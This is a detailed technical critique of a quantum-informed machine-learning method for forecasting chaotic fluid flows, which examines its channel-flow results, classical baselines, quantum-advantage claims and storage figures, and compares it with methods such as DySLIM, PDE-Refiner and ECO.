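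The static forecast still matches the average velocity at each height. It reproduces the log law, the standard rule that average speed rises with the logarithm of distance from the wall. Each height in the slice has 64 points across the channel's width, and where some have frozen at 11, others have frozen at 9, so their average is close to 10 even though nothing moves. A good velocity profile is therefore almost no evidence that a forecast is turbulent. Used as inflow, this forecast would supply the right average flow but no changing eddies.

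With either Q-Prior, the turbulent energy returns and is concentrated near the walls, as it should be. This is the best evidence in the channel test that the statistical terms help. A flow frozen on a typical frame would also nearly satisfy those terms, but the network without a prior got the histogram wrong, so its flow had frozen in a less typical state. Correcting the histogram may have moved training towards a network whose predicted flow keeps evolving, although Wang and colleagues don't test this explanation.

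### Did the quantum processor do better than the emulator?

The hardware Q-Prior gave smaller velocity errors than the emulated one but a worse velocity distribution. Noise on the processor can explain the worse distribution, because the Q-Prior supplies the distribution directly and noise would tend to flatten and shift its peak.

It's harder to see why a noisier target would reduce the velocity errors. Wang and colleagues take the improvement as a sign of "enhanced generalization and stability". The map probably compares time-averaged fields. Near the walls, the velocity fluctuates by roughly a quarter of its average, so two unrelated frames would differ by far more than 4 percent. Error in a time average is a reasonable measure, but it doesn't show that the hardware version followed the true flow more closely from moment to moment.

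The two versions differ in more than noise, and the team doesn't estimate how much the error map would change if they retrained the same network from a different random start. The safest reading is therefore that the hardware version did about as well as the emulated version, which is still a respectable result for a noisy processor.

### The two neural operators

Wang and colleagues also compared QIML with two neural operators, networks designed to learn how whole fields evolve. All the models trained on the same data and made their rollouts one frame at a time.

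| Forecaster | Parameters | Size relative to the Koopman network |
|---|---|---|
| Koopman network | 4,534,872 | 1 |
| Fourier neural operator | 35,971,333 | 7.9 |
| Markov neural operator | 45,823,681 | 10.1 |

The Fourier neural operator expands each grid point's single value into 128 channels. It then applies four layers. Each layer splits the field into waves with a Fourier transform, keeps the 32 lowest frequencies in each direction, multiplies them by learned weights and transforms the result back. A second path processes each grid point separately, and the layer adds the two results to its input. The final stage reduces the 128 channels to one.

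Nearly all the model's parameters are wave weights. The team describes compressing these weights, but four layers of uncompressed weights would need about 35.7 million parameters, almost the model's total. The model's size therefore reflects the chosen settings, and a smaller version might have performed similarly.

The Markov neural operator has similar layers plus a safeguard against runaway growth. Its designers built it for chaotic systems that lose energy, where a state far from the attractor should move back towards it. During training, the program also feeds in artificial states from outside the range of the data and teaches the network to shrink them by 20 percent per step. In a rollout, the model then blends the learned forecast f(x) with this fallback:

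next frame = ρ f(x) + (1 − ρ) × 0.8x

The weight ρ is close to 1 when the state x is of normal size and close to 0 when it is very large. Ten steps of the fallback alone would shrink a very large state to about 11 percent of its original size.

This safeguard keeps a forecast from blowing up but not from freezing. It could even do harm if ρ were slightly too low for normal states. With ρ = 0.99 and a learned step that preserves size, each frame would lose 0.2 percent of its size, or 18 percent over 100 steps. Wang and colleagues give the factor of 0.8 but not the settings that determine ρ, so readers can't rule this out. In a related criticism of the original Markov neural operator, He and colleagues note that nothing in its training objective guarantees the right long-run statistics.

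The evidence against both operators is a figure of snapshots from steps 10 to 100, a tenth as long as the main rollouts. Wang and colleagues write that most of the classical models either relaxed to an overly smooth average or developed unphysical patterns, while QIML with the hardware Q-Prior kept its structure best. They publish no error scores, spectra or turbulent energies for the two operators on this flow. A reader can spot an obvious failure in snapshots, such as a frozen field, but they are a weak basis for ranking forecasts that all differ from the truth.

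The one-frame rule applies to all the models, but it may put some at a disadvantage. The team acknowledges that developers usually train neural operators in other ways, such as predicting several frames at once, and that small errors build up when these models advance one frame at a time. The rule is especially restrictive for this flow because several past frames would contain clues about the fluid outside the slice that a single frame lacks. The results support the claim that these two models failed under these conditions, but not that neural operators in general can't forecast the channel.

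A larger problem with attributing the difference to the Q-Prior is that QIML differs from the operators in both its architecture and its statistical terms. Those terms depend only on the predicted velocities, so the team could have added them to either operator's training to test whether the Q-Prior also keeps a different network from failing.

Wang and colleagues overstate two parts of this comparison. They write that QIML beats all the baselines with "orders of magnitude" fewer parameters, but the operators are only 8 to 10 times larger, and the plain Koopman network is the same size as QIML's forecaster. They also claim in the abstract that QIML's forecasts outperform "leading PDE solvers", but these tests compared QIML with other neural networks, and a conventional solver produced the data used as the truth.

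### A classical network as the prior

The C-Prior experiment is a closer test of the Q-Prior because it keeps the forecaster's architecture and changes only the source of the target distribution. Wang and colleagues made the C-Prior with a variational autoencoder. Its encoder turns one velocity value into a bell-shaped distribution over a small code, and its decoder turns a code drawn from that distribution back into a velocity. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and keeps the codes close to a standard bell curve. After training, the decoder turns random codes from that curve into new velocities, whose frequencies form the C-Prior.

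The autoencoder never receives a whole frame, so the C-Prior can't contain spatial structure. Comparing it with the Q-Prior is therefore fair if the histogram account is correct, but the comparison would mean little if the location account is correct.

Forecasts made with the 124,418-parameter C-Prior had large-scale structure and a broad distribution of energy comparable to QIML's. After about step 20, however, the rollout varied less and less until it was nearly static. Its energy spectrum was also too low at small scales. In the main text, Wang and colleagues write that the classical prior "fails to faithfully capture" fine structures, but in the supplement they call the same deviations "modest" and say the prior "slightly underestimates" the end of the spectrum.

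The researchers also tried a C-Prior with 300 parameters, about as many as the Q-Prior. It didn't train stably, and it collapsed to an overly smooth result without meaningful small-scale statistics. They report only this size and one with 124,418 parameters, so the smallest C-Prior that works could be anywhere between the two. The failure at 300 could also come from that particular design or its training settings. Whether these results support the claim of a quantum advantage is a separate question from whether the forecasts were stable.

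The experiment is less controlled than the team suggests, because the two priors are trained on different objectives. The autoencoder minimises a reconstruction error and a penalty on its codes, while the circuit minimises the MMD. This can produce different errors in the learned distribution, yet the team writes that the priors differ only in how they represent the distribution, not in "data, objective, or training protocol".

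It's also puzzling that the C-Prior rollout locked. The supplement describes the difference between the two distributions as small and suggests that its effects build up over a rollout. However, the hardware Q-Prior led to forecasts with a visibly wrong velocity peak, and those forecasts didn't lock. Small inaccuracies in the target don't seem enough to explain which forecasts lock. The shape of the error, the weights of the loss terms, or chance differences between training runs could matter. Training each version several times and reporting how often it locked would help separate these explanations.

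### Was the Q-Prior essential?

Wang and colleagues write in the abstract that the Q-Prior trained on a quantum processor "proves essential" for the channel. Their Koopman network produced near-zero turbulent energy without statistical guidance, which is good evidence that it needed some. But the quantum processor wasn't essential, because the emulated Q-Prior also restored the turbulence.

The C-Prior result weakens the case that a Q-Prior is necessary. An entirely classical target recovered the large-scale structure before the rollout locked, so at least part of the benefit doesn't depend on a quantum circuit. The locking is a serious fault for inflow and is evidence in favour of the Q-Prior, but it comes from one classical design with no reported repeats.

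Even the network without a prior is a weaker classical model than it could be, because its published training objective leaves out three of Cheng and colleagues' conditions. Its collapse therefore doesn't show that a Koopman network trained with those conditions would collapse too.

A classical alternative for this flow already existed. Earlier work by He and colleagues trained a transformer on channel flow with a length-preserving constraint and no target distribution. They report stable long-term forecasts, with better short-term accuracy and long-run statistics than previous operator and transformer models. They and the QIML team used different test conditions, so the results don't show which method is better, but they are direct evidence that a forecaster can remain stable on channel flow without a Q-Prior. Xue is an author of both papers, yet Wang and colleagues neither test this transformer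 nor list the paper in their preprint's references.

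## How do other methods keep chaotic forecasts stable?

Several classical methods are also designed to stop long forecasts from blowing up, freezing or settling into the wrong statistics. The closest to QIML is DySLIM (Schiff, Wan and colleagues, 2024). Like QIML, it adds a statistical penalty to a forecaster's training, but it compares the predictions directly with samples of simulated flow, without a quantum circuit or any other trained model in between.

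### Comparing whole frames

During training, the forecaster starts from a batch of true frames and predicts ℓ steps ahead. The loss is

L = forecast error + λ₁ MMD²(starting frames, predictions) + λ₂ MMD²(true frames ℓ steps later, predictions)

If the true frames follow the invariant measure, so do the true frames ℓ steps later, and the two penalties have the same ideal value. They differ when the batch is small. The second penalty compares true and predicted frames from the same starting points, so a perfect forecast makes the two sets identical and the penalty zero for any batch size. QIML's histogram penalty may be above zero for a perfect forecast when the batch is small.

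The kernel in DySLIM compares entire frames:

k(u, v) = Σ σ²/(σ² + ‖u − v‖²)

where the sum runs over several widths σ. This makes the penalty sensitive to spatial structure. The earlier row of speeds 1, 1, 2, 4, 4, 2, 1, 1 and its shuffled version 4, 1, 1, 2, 1, 4, 2, 1 share a histogram, but the squared distance between them is 28. With a single width of σ = 2, their similarity is 4/(4 + 28) = 0.125. If one flow always had the first row and another always had the second, the squared MMD would be 1 + 1 − 2 × 0.125 = 1.75.

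Like QIML, DySLIM still needs the ordinary forecast error to rule out a frozen flow.

Schiff and colleagues added the penalties to three kinds of training. One-step training uses only the next frame. Curriculum training sums the errors over a rollout that lengthens during training. Pushforward training also makes a rollout but corrects only its last step, which saves memory. Curriculum and pushforward training both expose the network to its own imperfect predictions, which QIML's published procedure never does.

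### DySLIM's results

Two of DySLIM's test systems, the Kuramoto-Sivashinsky equation on 512 points and Kolmogorov flow on a 64 × 64 grid, are close to QIML's. On the Kuramoto-Sivashinsky equation, networks with curriculum training often blew up, and those with pushforward training settled into the wrong long-run behaviour. Adding the DySLIM penalties made both more stable and kept them near the true attractor. One-step training was too unstable even with the penalties. This is a little worrying for QIML because it applies its penalty to single steps, although the two teams used different networks.

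For Kolmogorov flow, the table gives errors without and with DySLIM, in hundredths.

| Training | Energy spectrum | Distribution of values | Correlation time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-step | 2.77 → 1.84 | 16.2 → 5.55 | 5.39 → 2.45 |
| Curriculum | 5.35 → 1.64 | 9.66 → 4.76 | 3.50 → 2.83 |
| Pushforward | 3.19 → 2.46 | 4.64 → 4.51 | 3.68 → 0.72 |

The correlation time measures how long the flow stays correlated with its earlier states, so a frozen forecast would do badly on it. For one-step training, however, the spectrum error weighted toward the most energetic waves worsened, rising from 0.44 to 0.85.

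DySLIM's larger benefit is that it makes training less sensitive to its settings. With 128 frames per batch, the plain one-step network had a spectrum error of 1.47, the lowest in the comparison, against 1.80 with DySLIM. With 256 frames per batch, its error jumped to 30.5, while the DySLIM version stayed at 1.90. A baseline's performance can therefore depend heavily on its training settings, so the plain Koopman network's collapse on channel flow may partly reflect how the team trained it.

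### The objection to DySLIM

Wang and colleagues cite DySLIM in their introduction but don't test it. They object that such methods have to estimate the invariant measure by sampling trajectories, which in their view can take a lot of computation and give inaccurate results, especially when the system has many dimensions.

The point about computation is weak for systems of this size, because the DySLIM penalties added at most two hours to training runs of 40 to 163 hours on Kolmogorov flow. However, the computation they require grows with the square of the batch size, because the MMD compares every pair of frames.

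Schiff and colleagues found that the first penalty becomes uninformative in large systems, where a batch covers the attractor sparsely and all the frames are far apart. For Kolmogorov flow, they set that penalty's weight, λ₁, to zero and relied on the second penalty.

QIML's Q-Prior, like DySLIM's target, comes from trajectory samples, and a circuit can't add information that its training samples lack. DySLIM matches whole frames, which is harder and brings more sampling error. If the histogram account is right, the Q-Prior is easier to estimate because it describes one velocity instead of 4,096 at once. An ordinary histogram would have the same advantage.

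### A prior with more spatial structure

Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), at the quantum computing company TuringQ and Shanghai Jiao Tong University, later extended QIML in *Conditional Quantum Priors for Chaotic Fluid Dynamics*. They trained one quantum prior for a range of flow conditions, such as different Reynolds numbers, so a new condition doesn't need a new circuit. For Kolmogorov flow, their target was a spectrum of the vorticity (the local rate of rotation), which contains information about length scales that a velocity histogram lacks. They also calculated the penalty from rollouts instead of single steps.

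They used QIML's datasets and forecaster designs for the Kuramoto-Sivashinsky equation and Kolmogorov flow, so this is the closest thing to an outside test of the idea. On Kolmogorov flow, the forecaster without a prior produced bands that hardly changed between steps 100 and 318, much like the frozen channel forecasts. With the prior, the flow kept changing and the mean squared error fell by 66 percent, from 196.34 to 66.74.

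Most of that gain probably came from correcting the average flow. The error in the time-averaged field fell from 96.68 to 0.62, and if the two measurements cover the same frames, that drop accounts for about three quarters of the total reduction in error. This is a real improvement, but it doesn't mean the forecast followed individual eddies much more closely.

On the Kuramoto-Sivashinsky equation, the error fell by only 1.42 percent over 500 steps, compared with the 17.25 percent that Wang and colleagues report over the first 100. The longer window may explain part of the difference, since errors level off once exact prediction is no longer possible. Zhou and colleagues suggest their baseline already matched the statistics well. For each system, they trained only one forecaster with the prior and one without, so it's hard to know how much of any difference is due to chance.

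The priors in these forecasts came from simulated circuits. When Zhou and colleagues compiled one of the circuits for an IBM processor, it needed 28,462 controlled-Z gates, and they roughly estimated the chance that every gate would work at about 5 in 10^46.

### Refining each frame

PDE-Refiner, a 2023 method by Lippe and colleagues, is designed to make each step more accurate at small scales instead of matching long-run statistics. A squared error gives these scales very little weight. If a frame contains a wave of amplitude 1 and a ripple of amplitude 0.01, losing the ripple adds only a ten-thousandth as much to the error as losing the wave. But in a nonlinear flow, errors in the ripple can eventually spread to the wave.

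*Zero-Shot Uncertainty Quantification using Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2024) sets out the procedure. The network first predicts the next frame, û⁰, from the previous frame. It then repeats a correction K times:

ûᵏ = ûᵏ⁻¹ + σₖz − σₖẑ

Here z is random noise that the program adds to the current estimate, and ẑ is the network's prediction of that noise, based partly on the previous frame. The noise hides details smaller than σₖ, so the network must reconstruct them to separate noise from flow. Later passes use smaller σₖ and correct finer details. With σₖ = 0.01, an error of 0.01 in the frame becomes an error of 1 in the predicted noise, so the ripple is no longer negligible in training.

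According to the survey *Artificial Intelligence for Science in Quantum, Atomistic, and Continuum Systems* (2023), PDE-Refiner's three refinement passes made rollouts substantially more stable on several fluid-dynamics tasks. Including the first prediction, each step takes four network evaluations, so a 1,000-step rollout takes 4,000. QIML's forecaster needs 1,000 because all its extra computation happens during training. PDE-Refiner needs only ordinary training frames, but it doesn't guarantee that the forecast will stay bounded or have the right statistics.

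PDE-Refiner's advantage over other networks also depends on the test. In *Do Neural PDE Solvers Learn the Right Dynamics?* (2026), its median error between steps 50 and 90 was 0.64, compared with 1.90 for a U-Net, 3.54 for an adaptive Fourier neural operator and 0.20 for the standard Fourier neural operator. The order was the same in two other versions of the test. The solvers' settings differed, so this isn't a clean ranking, but it is another reason not to generalise from the Fourier operator's poor results on channel flow.

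Adding noise to the training frames takes less compute and teaches the network to tolerate small errors in its input. *PDESpectralRefiner* (2025), which builds on PDE-Refiner, describes this approach as relatively popular. It would be easy to add to QIML's training.

### Guaranteeing bounded forecasts

Some methods build a limit into the forecaster itself. Sunbochen Tang, Navid Azizan and Themistoklis Sapsis published one such method in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences, and Chandler reported on it in the November 2026 MIT News article *New approach enables physically consistent AI models of chaotic systems*.

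In an earlier paper, *Learning Chaotic Dynamics with Embedded Dissipativity*, Tang, Sapsis and Azizan (2024) trained a network to learn both a system's motion and an energy-like function V. Outside a learned region where V is at most c, a projection layer changes the predicted motion so that V always decreases. The forecast can behave chaotically inside the region but can't escape to infinity. The Markov neural operator also pulls back very large states, but its users have to choose in advance where this starts.

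A related MIT method does the same for step-by-step forecasts of whole fields. Goertzen, Tang and Azizan (2025), in *ECO*, require each new frame to satisfy

V(next) ≤ α[V(now) + max(0, c − V(now))]

where α is slightly less than 1. If V is above c, it has to fall by at least a factor of α. If it is already below c, the next value can't exceed αc. When a prediction breaks the rule, the projection layer pulls it towards a learned centre.

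Suppose α = 0.9, c = 100 and V is the sum of the squared velocities. If the current frame has V = 400, the limit for the next is 360. If the model predicts a frame with V = 500, the method multiplies every velocity by √(360/500), or about 0.85, to bring V down to 360. V then falls by at least 10% per step until it reaches 100 or less, which takes at most 14 steps from V = 400. If the current frame has V = 50, the limit is 90, and a prediction with V = 80 needs no correction. The actual method switches smoothly between correcting and not correcting, which loosens the limit slightly, but Goertzen and colleagues prove that forecasts remain bounded.

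This guarantee is much stronger than any that QIML or DySLIM provides, but it only prevents forecasts from blowing up. A forecast that freezes at V = 50, or one in which all motion stops, still satisfies the rule forever. The plain Koopman network froze on channel flow instead of blowing up, so a limit on energy would not have fixed it.

Tang and colleagues tested their method on Lorenz 63, a three-variable model of convection, on the larger Lorenz 96 system, and on a truncated Kuramoto-Sivashinsky equation. Goertzen and colleagues studied the Kuramoto-Sivashinsky and Navier-Stokes equations, for which they report stable forecasts that captured the long-run statistics.

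Another approach tries to avoid training for each system. *Panda* (Lai et al., 2026) trained a forecaster on many simulated low-dimensional systems, then applied it to chaotic systems it had not encountered. The forecaster preserved short-term accuracy and statistical distributions, and could also forecast partial differential equations without retraining. These results are empirical and, unlike the MIT methods, come with no guarantee.

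### Quantum reservoir computing

Quantum reservoir computing uses a quantum system in the forecasting itself. A reservoir is a fixed system that reacts to a sequence of inputs and keeps some memory of them:

r_{t+1} = F(r_t, u_t), û_{t+1} = Wr_{t+1}

Here u is the state of the flow and r is a list of features measured from the reservoir. Training leaves F fixed and fits only the matrix W, called the readout, by ordinary linear regression. In the quantum version, the input sets the angles of some gates, other fixed gates mix the qubits, and the measurement results provide the features.

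This avoids QIML's slow adjustment of circuit angles, but the quantum device has to run at every step of the forecast. With 20,000 shots per step, a 1,000-step rollout takes 20 million shots, or about 28 minutes at 12,000 shots per second. A QIML frame is also too large for a short ten-qubit circuit. The frame has 4,096 values, while ten qubits provide only 1,023 independent outcome probabilities to use as features, and the circuit has far too few gates to encode each value separately. The frame would have to be compressed first, which brings back the data-loading problem that QIML avoids.

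A simple readout doesn't guarantee stable long forecasts, either. Tang and colleagues note that classical reservoirs have captured long-run statistics well, but that some blew up after reaching a state unlike their training data.

Zhou and colleagues' photonic experiment also kept one part fixed and trained another. They measured how an optical circuit responded to different settings, then trained only the classical part that combined these fixed responses. The output was a distribution over 256 bins for either Lorenz 63 or Kolmogorov flow. The system wasn't a reservoir forecaster, because it had no memory of past inputs and predicted no frames.

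### How comparable are the tests?

The table sets out the methods that work with an ordinary neural forecaster.

| Method | Guarantee | What it needs | Reported tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| QIML | None | Distribution of velocities | Kuramoto-Sivashinsky, Kolmogorov, channel |
| DySLIM | None | Samples of whole frames | Lorenz 63, Kuramoto-Sivashinsky, Kolmogorov |
| Zhou and colleagues' prior | None | Chosen statistics at several flow conditions | Lorenz 63, Kuramoto-Sivashinsky, Kolmogorov |
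| PDE-Refiner | None | Ordinary training frames | Several fluid-dynamics tasks |
| Tang and colleagues' method | Bounded forecasts | A system that loses energy when far from its attractor | Lorenz 63, Lorenz 96, truncated Kuramoto-Sivashinsky |
| ECO | Bounded forecasts | The same | Kuramoto-Sivashinsky, Navier-Stokes |

Wang and colleagues did not compare QIML directly with any of the other methods in the table, or with a quantum reservoir. Their later paper applies the approach to channel flow and weather, and its baselines are again neural operators and a Koopman network without a prior. Zhou and colleagues discuss DySLIM but compare their forecasts only with and without their own prior.

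The published numbers aren't directly comparable. Even where the equation and grid size match, as with DySLIM and QIML on Kolmogorov flow, the teams used different forecasters, data and error measures.

A direct comparison with DySLIM would be fairly easy to run, because its penalties work with any forecaster and both its code and QIML's flow data are public. Training the same Koopman network with each penalty, over the same rollout length and with several random starts, would show whether the Q-Prior does better than samples taken directly from the simulation.

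## Does the quantum circuit give an advantage over classical means?

Wang and colleagues claim an advantage in representation and memory, not in speed. By their account, a circuit of 10 or 15 qubits summarises a flow's long-run statistics in at most about 300 numbers, and this summary makes the forecasts more stable and accurate. They acknowledge that better classical algorithms have matched many earlier claims of quantum advantage, and say only that nobody has yet reproduced the principle behind this one classically in this application.

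The model offers a practical quantum advantage only if a statistical target improves the forecasts, a circuit is a good way to store that target, and a quantum processor does something that an ordinary computer can't do as easily. The comparisons with and without the Q-Prior are fairly good evidence that a statistical target helps, but they can't show that the target should come from a circuit, because the network without the Q-Prior had no statistical target at all.

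The claim also grew as the team revised the preprint. In the first version, they wrote that the Q-Prior's benefits arose "even without achieving full quantum advantage", and in the abstract they compared QIML only with classical models without a Q-Prior. In a later revision, they added the two neural operators and a discussion of the word "advantage". Wang and colleagues wrote in that discussion that they had "deliberately refrained from prominently using this term" and suggested that large classical generative models might eventually match their forecasts, but they didn't list such a model among their baselines.

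The team added "practical quantum advantage" to the paper's title in version 5, in March 2026. Along with the stronger title, that version added a classical statistical target, the C-Prior. But the C-Prior is a neural network trained on a different objective, and the team did not test much simpler classical targets.

### The argument from Holevo's bound

The theoretical case for an advantage is that n qubits have 2ⁿ amplitudes (32,768 for fifteen qubits), so a list of D numbers could in principle fit into the amplitudes of log₂ D qubits. Wang and colleagues call this logarithmic compression and treat it as the source of the quantum advantage.

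The obvious obstacle to an advantage is Holevo's bound, a 1973 theorem that measuring n qubits can recover at most n ordinary bits of information. A ten-qubit circuit therefore gives at most ten bits per shot, even though its state has 1,024 amplitudes, and 20,000 shots give at most 200,000 bits, or 25 kilobytes. Recovering every amplitude of a large state would eliminate the saving, because the number of shots needed grows exponentially with the number of qubits.

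The team's answer is that the forecaster needs only the invariant measure, not the whole dataset. A chaotic flow that loses energy spends its time on an attractor, which is a small part of the space of possible states, so its measure should contain relatively little information. If C(μ, ε) is the least information that specifies the measure μ to within an error ε, then

C(μ, ε) ≪ 2ⁿ

They add that training only needs estimates of the loss, and that the number of shots required grows polynomially, not exponentially, with the number of angles and 1/ε.

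Both points are reasonable, but neither depends on quantum mechanics. If a small amount of information can specify the measure, then a short classical description of it also exists. Estimating a loss from samples works for any source of samples, including an ordinary table of probabilities.

A quantum state on Garnet lasts for tens of microseconds. The team stores the angles in a file on an ordinary disk, and the network's training script loads a list of probabilities. Holevo's bound doesn't restrict the angles or the probabilities, and storing them doesn't use a quantum state's memory capacity.

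The angles can't encode an arbitrary list, either. A list of 1,024 probabilities has 1,023 independent numbers, so a circuit with 120 angles can reproduce only a small subset of the possible distributions. It succeeds when the target is simple enough to be close to one of these. A smooth histogram with one or two humps probably is, but a classical formula can also describe such a histogram with few numbers. A weighted sum of eight bell curves, for instance, has 23 independent numbers: eight centres, eight widths and seven weights.

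### Are chaotic measures hard for classical models?

In the last section of the supplement, Wang and colleagues give reasons to expect a deeper difference between quantum and classical models. They consider the full invariant measure, in which each string describes the complete state of the flow. The attractor is a fractal, so a model has to exclude exponentially many regions of impossible states. Chaos also spreads each variable's influence through the whole system, creating correlations among many distant points. Such correlations are hard to capture with models that link only neighbouring variables, while a quantum circuit can entangle all its qubits in relatively few layers.

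The UCL researchers cite a 2022 paper by Gao and colleagues, *Enhancing generative models via quantum correlations*, which they take to suggest that local classical models may need super-polynomially many parameters for some distributions with global correlations. "Super-polynomially" means that the number of parameters grows faster than any fixed power of the system's size, n. For example, going from 10 variables to 20 multiplies n³ by 8, but it multiplies 2ⁿ, which is super-polynomial, by 1,024.

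Wang and colleagues describe these distributions as contextual and non-local, properties characteristic of quantum correlations, but don't show that the measure of a turbulent flow shares them. They acknowledge that a fully rigorous lower bound, meaning a proof of the minimum any classical model would need, is still an open problem for chaotic measures. They also describe the proposed link between quantum circuits and the Koopman operator as heuristic.

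The classical models the UCL team discusses are fairly weak: random fields with short-range links, restricted Boltzmann machines with limited connections, and convolutional networks. The team doesn't include transformers, although attention links distant positions directly and the team's own forecaster uses it.

They also argue that the circuit has an advantage in sampling. Classical programs often sample a complicated distribution by making a long series of small random changes, and they can get stuck in one region for a long time. A circuit gives an independent sample with every shot. But a classical variational autoencoder like the one behind the C-Prior also gives independent samples.

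An ordinary solver can also sample these flows, and it is a compact description of the measure. The Kuramoto-Sivashinsky equation, its constants, the domain length and the grid size fit into a few lines of code, and together they determine the joint statistics of all 512 points. Any proof of a quantum advantage would have to account for this. Learning the measure from data without knowing the equation might still be hard for classical models, but that is a narrower claim than saying they can't represent it compactly.

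None of this applies directly to the team's trained circuits if their strings represent velocity bins, because a histogram of single velocities contains no correlations between distant points.

### Checking the storage figures

Wang and colleagues support the memory claim by comparing the size of the circuit files with the size of the simulated data. For two of the flows, their storage table gives much higher ratios than the detailed calculations in the supplement. The last column of the comparison below repeats those calculations but replaces each circuit with an ordinary 256-bin histogram, at eight bytes per bin.

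| Flow | Circuit files in the storage table | Ratio in the storage table | Ratio from the detailed sums | Ratio with 256-bin histograms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kuramoto-Sivashinsky | 0.25 MB | 1,200 | 250 | 130 |
| Kolmogorov | 0.40 MB | 1,000 | 360 | 260 |
| Channel, emulator | 2.3 MB | 220 | 200 | 430 |

For the Kuramoto-Sivashinsky equation, the team reduced each trajectory to 256 frames of 128 points. At eight bytes per value, one trajectory takes about 0.25 MB and all 1,200 take about 300 MB. Each trajectory has its own circuit file of about 1 kB, so the circuit files total about 1.2 MB, and the raw data is about 250 times larger. The table gives 0.25 MB as the size of all the circuit files, but this may be the size of one raw trajectory, entered by mistake. The main text gives the total as 1.4 MB.

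The Kolmogorov figures don't match either. The table lists 400 MB of raw data, but the detailed calculation gives 160 MB for one trajectory and 6.4 GB for all 40. The ratio of 360 comes from comparing the 320 snapshots of one trajectory with 320 circuit files.

The detailed sums for channel flow include all three velocity components, while those for Kolmogorov flow include only one. Counting one component for channel flow too reduces the raw data to about 175 MB, or about 70 times the size of the circuit files. The forecaster trains on smaller frames of 64 × 64 points. At the same precision, 595 of these frames take up 19.5 MB, only about eight times the size of the circuit files.

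Ratios like these mostly measure how much detail a summary leaves out. An ordinary histogram leaves out nearly all of it too, so it also has ratios above 100 for all three flows. The training script appears to load one Q-Prior per flow. If so, a single 2 kB histogram could summarize all 300 MB of the Kuramoto-Sivashinsky data, a ratio of about 150,000, but that wouldn't show that histograms are an exceptional way to store data.

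A fairer test is to compare the circuit with the histogram it reproduces. A 256-bin histogram, the size the team used on the quantum processor, takes 2,048 bytes, and 240 angles take 1,920 bytes, so they are nearly the same size. The circuit files are larger than the histograms would be, at about 3.4 kB each as implied by the team's storage table, presumably because they contain more than the angles.

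The circuits save space at higher resolution. A histogram with 1,024 bins takes about 8 kB, compared with 1.0 kB for 120 angles and 1.4 kB for 180. With 32,768 bins, it takes 262 kB, more than 100 times as much as the angles. But one reduced Kuramoto-Sivashinsky trajectory contains only 32,768 values, an average of 32 per bin with 1,024 bins, and much of the extra detail is therefore random variation. The program must also expand the angles into the full list of probabilities before it can calculate the KL term.

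Wang and colleagues make a similar comparison with neural networks, estimating that even a pared-down fully connected network would need about 250,000 parameters to represent a distribution over 1,024 points. A plain table needs 1,023 numbers, so the network is more than 200 times larger than the table it is meant to compress.

The Q-Prior doesn't replace the raw data, because training the forecaster still requires pairs of true frames to calculate the next-frame error. A computing centre that received only a Q-Prior therefore couldn't train the forecaster, although the team imagines centres exchanging compact Q-Priors instead of large datasets. To make forecasts without training, a centre would need the trained network, which takes about 18 MB in single precision, but not the Q-Prior.

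A small file of statistics could still help a centre that had some frames of its own but too few to estimate the flow's long-run behaviour, though a 2 kB histogram would serve the same purpose.

### Running the circuit on an ordinary computer

An emulator keeps all the amplitudes in a list and updates them for each gate. To rotate a qubit about the y-axis by an angle θ, it pairs up the strings that differ only in that qubit. If their amplitudes are a and b, the new values are

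a′ = cos(θ/2)a − sin(θ/2)b, b′ = sin(θ/2)a + cos(θ/2)b

A controlled-Z gate only changes signs. After the last gate, the squared magnitudes give every probability exactly, without sampling error.

The ten-qubit channel circuit has about 310 gates, so emulating it takes about 260,000 updates to individual amplitudes. A laptop can do this in a few milliseconds. The difficulty comes with size, because each extra qubit doubles the list. At 16 bytes per amplitude, the memory grows as follows:

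| Qubits | Amplitudes | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 16 kB |
| 15 | 32,768 | 0.5 MB |
| 20 | About 1 million | 17 MB |
| 30 | About 1 billion | 17 GB |
| 40 | About 1 trillion | 18 TB |
| 50 | About 1 quadrillion | 18 PB |

Every circuit in the study is at the easy end of this table. Two of the three flows were tested only in emulation, and all the percentage improvements that Wang and colleagues report come from those two. For Kolmogorov flow, the Q-Prior reduced the mean squared error over the first 100 steps by 6.57 percent and the error in the energy spectrum by 14.16 percent. Both reductions are less than half the headline figures for the Kuramoto-Sivashinsky equation.

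Some of the publicity is therefore misleading. Coveney told IQM that the team was already showing a "significant advantage with a NISQ device", meaning one of today's noisy quantum processors. The same article says the method improved accuracy by around a fifth. The closest published figure is the 17.25 percent for the Kuramoto-Sivashinsky equation, which was obtained without a quantum processor.

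At this size, the circuit is effectively a classical model, a formula that uses sines, cosines, sums and squares to turn a few hundred angles into a list of probabilities. Even if the formula were unusually good at storing velocity histograms, anyone could use it without a quantum processor. The processor's noise might conceivably have helped on channel flow, where the hardware version had the smaller velocity errors, but adding random noise to an emulated circuit would be a much cheaper way to get that effect.

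### The missing control

The most informative experiment would be to train the same Koopman network with the same loss, but with the data's own histogram in place of the Q-Prior. The team already had this histogram, and the training script can load it. Several runs with each target, from different random starts, would show whether any difference between the two targets' results was larger than the variation between runs.

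If the two sets of forecasts were equally good, the circuit would have added nothing beyond the histogram. This seems the most likely result, because the Q-Prior approximates the histogram. The 595 channel snapshots contain about 22 million velocity values, an average of 86,000 for each of 256 bins, while a batch of 20,000 shots averages 78 per bin. Nearby velocities are similar, so the 86,000 values carry less information than independent ones would, but the histogram is probably still more accurate than the distribution measured on the processor.

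The Q-Prior could do better if its errors happened to be useful. A circuit with a few hundred angles can't reproduce every random bump in a fine histogram, so it may smooth the target. It will also rarely give a bin a probability of exactly zero, which helps keep the KL term finite. A lightly smoothed histogram would have both properties, so the experiment should include one.

It should also include a compact classical fit of about the same size as the circuit. The sum of bell curves is one option. A tensor network is a closer match, because it also builds up a probability from the binary digits of the bin number. It stores two small matrices for each digit, one for 0 and one for 1. To find the probability of a string, it multiplies the matrices that its digits select and squares the result:

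P(x₁x₂…x₁₀) ∝ (A₁[x₁] A₂[x₂] … A₁₀[x₁₀])²

The first matrix is a single row and the last is a single column, so the product is one number. With ten digits and matrices no larger than 4 × 4, the model has 232 parameters, close to the 240 angles in the hardware circuit. It can exactly represent the square of any cubic polynomial in the bin number, as well as many other smooth curves.

A circuit can be more compact than a tensor network for the distributions that the circuit produces. If its qubits form a line, the four-layer Kuramoto-Sivashinsky circuit has 120 angles, and writing it exactly as a tensor network can take up to 680 complex numbers. Testing which form suits velocity histograms better would take very little computing. Even if the circuit proved clearly more compact, it would save only a few kilobytes.

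The C-Prior experiment can't settle any of this, because it tested only neural networks.

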